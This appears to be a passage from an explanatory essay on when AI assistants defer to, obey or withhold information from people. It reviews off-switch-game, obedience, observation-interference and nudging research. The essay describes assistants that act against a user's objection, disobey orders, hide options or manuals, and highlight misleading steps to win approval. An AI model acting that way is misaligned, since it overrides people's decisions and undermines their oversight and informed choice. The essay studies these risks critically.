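The assistant may be wrong about how often she errs. If it thinks β is 0.5 when it is really 2, it will act without asking, and she will lose 0.36 units on average. If it thinks β is 2 when it is really 0.5, it will defer, and she will lose 0.14. This comparison favours deferring, but if she decided at random, deferring would lose her 0.6 and the comparison would favour acting.

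Being unsure about β doesn't favour deferring either. Suppose the assistant gives even odds to β = 0.2 and β = 2. Deferring then yields 1.18 on average, slightly less than acting, although it would yield 1.40 if β were known to be 1.1, the average of the two. Her accuracy rises more slowly as β increases, so the gain at β = 2 doesn't make up for the loss at β = 0.2. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models this uncertainty as a chance move that decides whether the person is rational. According to Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, the irrational person in that model always picks the worse option. In the programmer's example, the assistant should then defer only if it is more than 80% sure that she is rational. If an irrational person answers at random instead, the threshold falls to 60%.

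When there are many decisions to come, it is worth testing her judgement on a few changes whose merits the team already knows. An assistant that found out which β was right would defer to the careful judge and act for the careless one. It would average 1.38 per decision, 0.18 more than it would get by always acting.

The assistant's confidence in the change may also be wrong, and such an error affects the value of acting more than the value of deferring. If the change is in fact good only half the time, acting yields an average of 0, while deferring to a judge with β = 0.5 still yields 0.46.

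These two estimates also affect each other. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that a change is good, considers β = 0.2 (careless) and β = 2 (careful) equally likely, and sees her reject the change. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is careless rises from 50% to 86%, while the probability that the change is good falls only from 95% to 83%. If the assistant had known she was careful, the rejection would have cut its confidence in the change to 26%. Because it doesn't know this, it still expects to gain 1.34 units by making the change against her wishes. An assistant that starts out overconfident can therefore treat her objection mainly as evidence that she is careless.

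### Obedience

In the off-switch game, a robot that waits must accept the person's decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that hears an order first and then decides whether to follow it. The robot learns the person's preferences from her orders over many rounds, and she chooses those orders by the Boltzmann rule.

With a correct model, such a robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and it does better if the person ever makes mistakes. It has to disobey sometimes to gain this advantage. The advantage is eventually larger with a person who makes more mistakes, but it takes longer to appear because her orders are worse evidence of what she wants.

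A wrong β does no harm if the robot has no prior and adopts the preferences that best fit her orders. If the robot combines her orders with a prior, a wrong β can mislead it, because β determines how much weight the orders get. The robot with a prior does best when β is right, but Milli and colleagues suggest that a less ambitious method may be safer. Their result doesn't cover a judge whose errors lean in one direction.

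Leaving out something the user cares about is more dangerous. Suppose an assistant can write a patch of 10, 20 or 30 lines, and its model of her preferences covers only whether she likes short or long patches. She orders the 20-line patch because it is the only one that works with a colleague's code. In the assistant's model, a user who likes short patches would want 10 lines and one who likes long patches would want 30, so no preference makes 20 lines the best choice. The assistant will treat her order as a mistake however often she repeats it.

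In Milli and colleagues' simulations, a robot whose model lacked some relevant features disobeyed too much and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a way to detect the problem. The robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally, then checks whether the preferences it would infer from each order alone would have led it to obey that order. With an adequate model, they nearly always should. If they often don't, the robot keeps obeying. This version did better than the original when features were missing and equally well when they weren't. The programming assistant would fail the check every time she ordered 20 lines, so it would learn to follow her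 orders over its own model.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err towards obedience for now. Their simulations support erring towards obedience when the robot's model leaves out features that matter to the person. The case for obedience is weaker if the person's orders could do serious harm, a possibility their simulations don't include.

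### Learning her preferences before deciding

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed some uncertainty without explaining where it came from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) derives that uncertainty from preference learning. The person first tells the assistant which option she prefers in each of several pairs, sometimes mistakenly. The assistant uses her answers to estimate her values, then acts, defers or does nothing.

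The proven results are like those in the original game. An assistant with no uncertainty about a person's values should never defer to her if she errs, and an uncertain one should defer only if its uncertainty outweighs her errors. In a simulation of 1,000 cases with 30 noisy preferences each, an assistant that kept only its single best estimate of her values never deferred. Three others tracked their uncertainty with varying precision, and their decisions differed little from one another.

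Benavoli and colleagues conclude that developers should avoid models that give no measure of uncertainty. This is good advice, but the simulation adds little support for it, because we can already infer that an assistant that treats its estimate as certain will calculate that a user's veto can only make the outcome worse. Developers can also require an assistant to ask before certain actions, whatever it calculates.

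The time she spends answering reduces the benefit of deferring. In the example with values of 2 and −2, deferring beats acting by 0.40 for a faultless judge but by only 0.16 at β = 1, where an answer that takes 0.2 units of her attention isn't worth asking for. Benavoli and colleagues show that if any such loss of attention is counted, an assistant that is certain of her values won't defer even to a faultless person. They suggest that someone who values the off switch shouldn't penalise communication. But reading nine hundred lines takes the programmer's time whether or not the assistant counts it, so shorter questions would be a better solution.

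Benavoli and colleagues assume that when two options are too close for a person to tell apart, she returns both and incurs a small penalty for being imprecise. Under this assumption, an assistant that knows her values should never ask her about such a pair. An assistant that is unsure of her values must judge deferral by either the worse or the better of the two possible outcomes. Judging by the worse outcome is more cautious and makes the assistant defer less often.

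Forced choices between incomparable options can produce apparent errors, which Benavoli and colleagues analyse in a later paper. These can weaken the assistant's reason to defer on other questions. Suppose she judges comparable pairs with β = 2, and their options are 2 units apart, so she picks the better one 98% of the time. The other half of her pairs are incomparable, and she picks between those at random. If the assistant assumes every pair is 2 units apart, she seems to be right only 74% of the time, which implies a β of about 0.53. That is below the 0.69 needed in the earlier example, so the assistant would stop deferring to her even on questions she answers well. Letting her reply "I can't compare these" would avoid the mistake.

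### When it can pay to withhold information

An assistant that defers to a person can still influence her decision through what it shows her. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask when an assistant that shares a person's goals would keep information from her. They count an action as interference if it gives the person less information than an otherwise equivalent action.

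In one example, a person has to run a command with one of two flags. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary that identifies the better flag but not its value. With the summary, she expects the better flag to be worth 4.

| Sharpness (β) | Average result with the summary | Average result with the manual |
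|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.94 |

At β = 1, the summary is better than the manual. With the manual, she learns half the time that only 1 unit is at stake, and she then picks the wrong flag 27% of the time. With the summary, she always thinks 4 units are at stake, so she errs only 2% of the time. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every β, there is a decision in which the best assistant withholds information from a Boltzmann judge.

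Their informal explanation, that people are more likely to misread a long manual, is plausible, but the formula doesn't include length. The whole effect comes from her being careless when little is at stake. It reverses for a less careful judge, with a β below about 0.78. The manual is then better, because she makes too many mistakes when 7 units are at stake but she thinks only 4 are. An assistant that assumes the wrong β could therefore withhold information that would have helped her.

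Emmons and colleagues identify two other motives for interference. An assistant may interfere to convey something it can't tell the user directly. For example, if it knows which versions of a program will work on her computer, it can remove the others from the list she sees. This motive disappears if the assistant has no private information, or if it can freely send her any message. An assistant may also interfere to learn the user's preferences. In another example, it disguises a choice between two similar machines as a choice between two very different ones, to find out which kind she likes. This motive disappears if she and the assistant can both communicate freely.

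These reassuring results assume that the human makes the best possible use of what she learns. They don't apply to a Boltzmann judge, who might make a worse choice when the assistant tells her everything. The assistant's incentive to withhold information from her disappears only if she makes no errors or if more detail helps with the particular decision.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing one of five products. Each product has two attributes, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. She sees one attribute of every product. The assistant sees the other attribute for only two of them, and can hide products from her. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five. Leaving only the product it rates highest gives her an average value of about 1.21, compared with 1.00 for a random pick. If she made no errors in using the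 attribute she sees, she would average 1.33 with all five available, so hiding four would make her worse off. In a second test, they varied how much information the assistant had. When it had none that she lacked, hiding products only lowered the result.

### Steering attention and teaching

A designer can also steer a person without hiding anything, by changing how a choice is presented while leaving every option available. Psychologists and economists call this a *nudge*. In *Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents* (2023), Frederick Callaway, Mathew Hardy and Thomas Griffiths model a decision as a series of mental steps that each take effort. A nudge changes which steps are worth taking. Their model accounts for the effects of default options, suggested alternatives and highlighted information, and they checked its predictions in experiments that tracked which information people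 looked at. They then used the model to construct nudges automatically, and these improved people's decisions more than nudges based on simple rules of thumb.

The reader of the 200-step proof finds the flaw only 20% of the time by checking 40 random steps. If the assistant highlighted the 40 steps it rates most likely to be wrong, and these included the flaw 70% of the time, she would find it 70% of the time by checking those instead. But an assistant trained to win her approval could highlight 40 sound steps, and she would miss the flaw every time.

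Better presentation can raise the quality of a decision today without making the person a better judge. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, study an algorithm that chooses which information a person sees when she learns from using it. Their main example is a doctor who predicts a patient's risk from medical tests. A test's importance is a number a, and the doctor believes it is h. Showing her the test reduces her average squared error by

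a² − (a − h)²

The first term is how informative the test is, and the second is how badly she misreads it. In their example, the true importances of three tests are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but she believes they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. The most informative test does more harm than good at first, because she relies on it far too heavily. In the table, she is assumed to understand a test perfectly after using it once.

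| Tests shown | Error on the first patient | Error on each later patient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| The two less important tests | 0.0925 | 0.09 |
| All three | 0.2525 | 0 |

With only one or two patients, the algorithm should withhold the most important test from her. With three or more, it should show her all the tests and accept the early mistakes. If later patients count for less, the choice also depends on how fast she learns. Under their formula for gradual learning, showing this quick learner the most important test is worthwhile if each patient counts at least 64% as much as the one before. If she keeps 90% of her misjudgement after each use, the threshold rises to about 90%.

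Noti and colleagues prove that there is always a best plan that shows the same set of tests every time, so the algorithm never needs to start with easy tests and move on to harder ones. The proof assumes that the person learns about each test separately and only by using it. In code review, experience with medium-sized changes probably helps with large ones, so a gradual approach could work better. An assistant that only proposes twelve-line patches may suit a reviewer's present ability but give them no chance to improve it.

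### Autonomy and manipulation

One argument for this kind of help is that every display leaves something out. Noti and colleagues mention weather apps that show humidity, which most people can interpret, instead of the dew point, which better reflects how uncomfortable the air feels. Few users would feel wronged by this. The programmer might choose the short summary herself if asked, and an assistant that steers her towards what she values is at least aiming at her own goals.

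The objection is that she is entitled to make up her own mind about her own code, even if she sometimes does it badly. An assistant that hides the manual may get a better choice from her on average, but it has also decided how much she should know. The calculations above subtract nothing for this because they count only the value of the outcome. A designer could add a term for how much she values deciding for herself, but would have to estimate it, and the choices she makes while the assistant is secretly steering her are poor evidence of it.

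When an algorithm adapts to a person's limits, Noti and colleagues find no formal difference between simplifying the problem for her and manipulating her, since in both cases she gets less informative material because of those limits. They think people's reactions depend on the context. For example, they think it would be undesirable for an algorithm to lead a doctor to order costly or invasive tests that were less informative than others available.

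Stakes alone seem an inadequate test, since tricking someone would be manipulative even over something small. A better test is whether the help would still work if the user knew about it. She can still learn which flag is better from a summary she knows is a summary, and check highlighted steps she knows the assistant chose. But if she knew that the choice between two machines was a disguise, she would have no reason to answer it as a real choice. Undisclosed probes have the same problem. The test isn't sufficient, because a default can keep influencing people who know about it if changing it takes effort.

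Emmons and colleagues suggest that designers tell users when an assistant withholds information and let them override it. This also protects a user whom the assistant has misjudged. If the assistant hides four of five products, she can pick only the fifth, which reveals nothing about her taste or how carefully she chooses, so the assistant can go on mistakenly believing that she chooses at random. If it shows her a summary with a link to the full manual, she can open the manual when she needs it, and the assistant can learn from how often she does.
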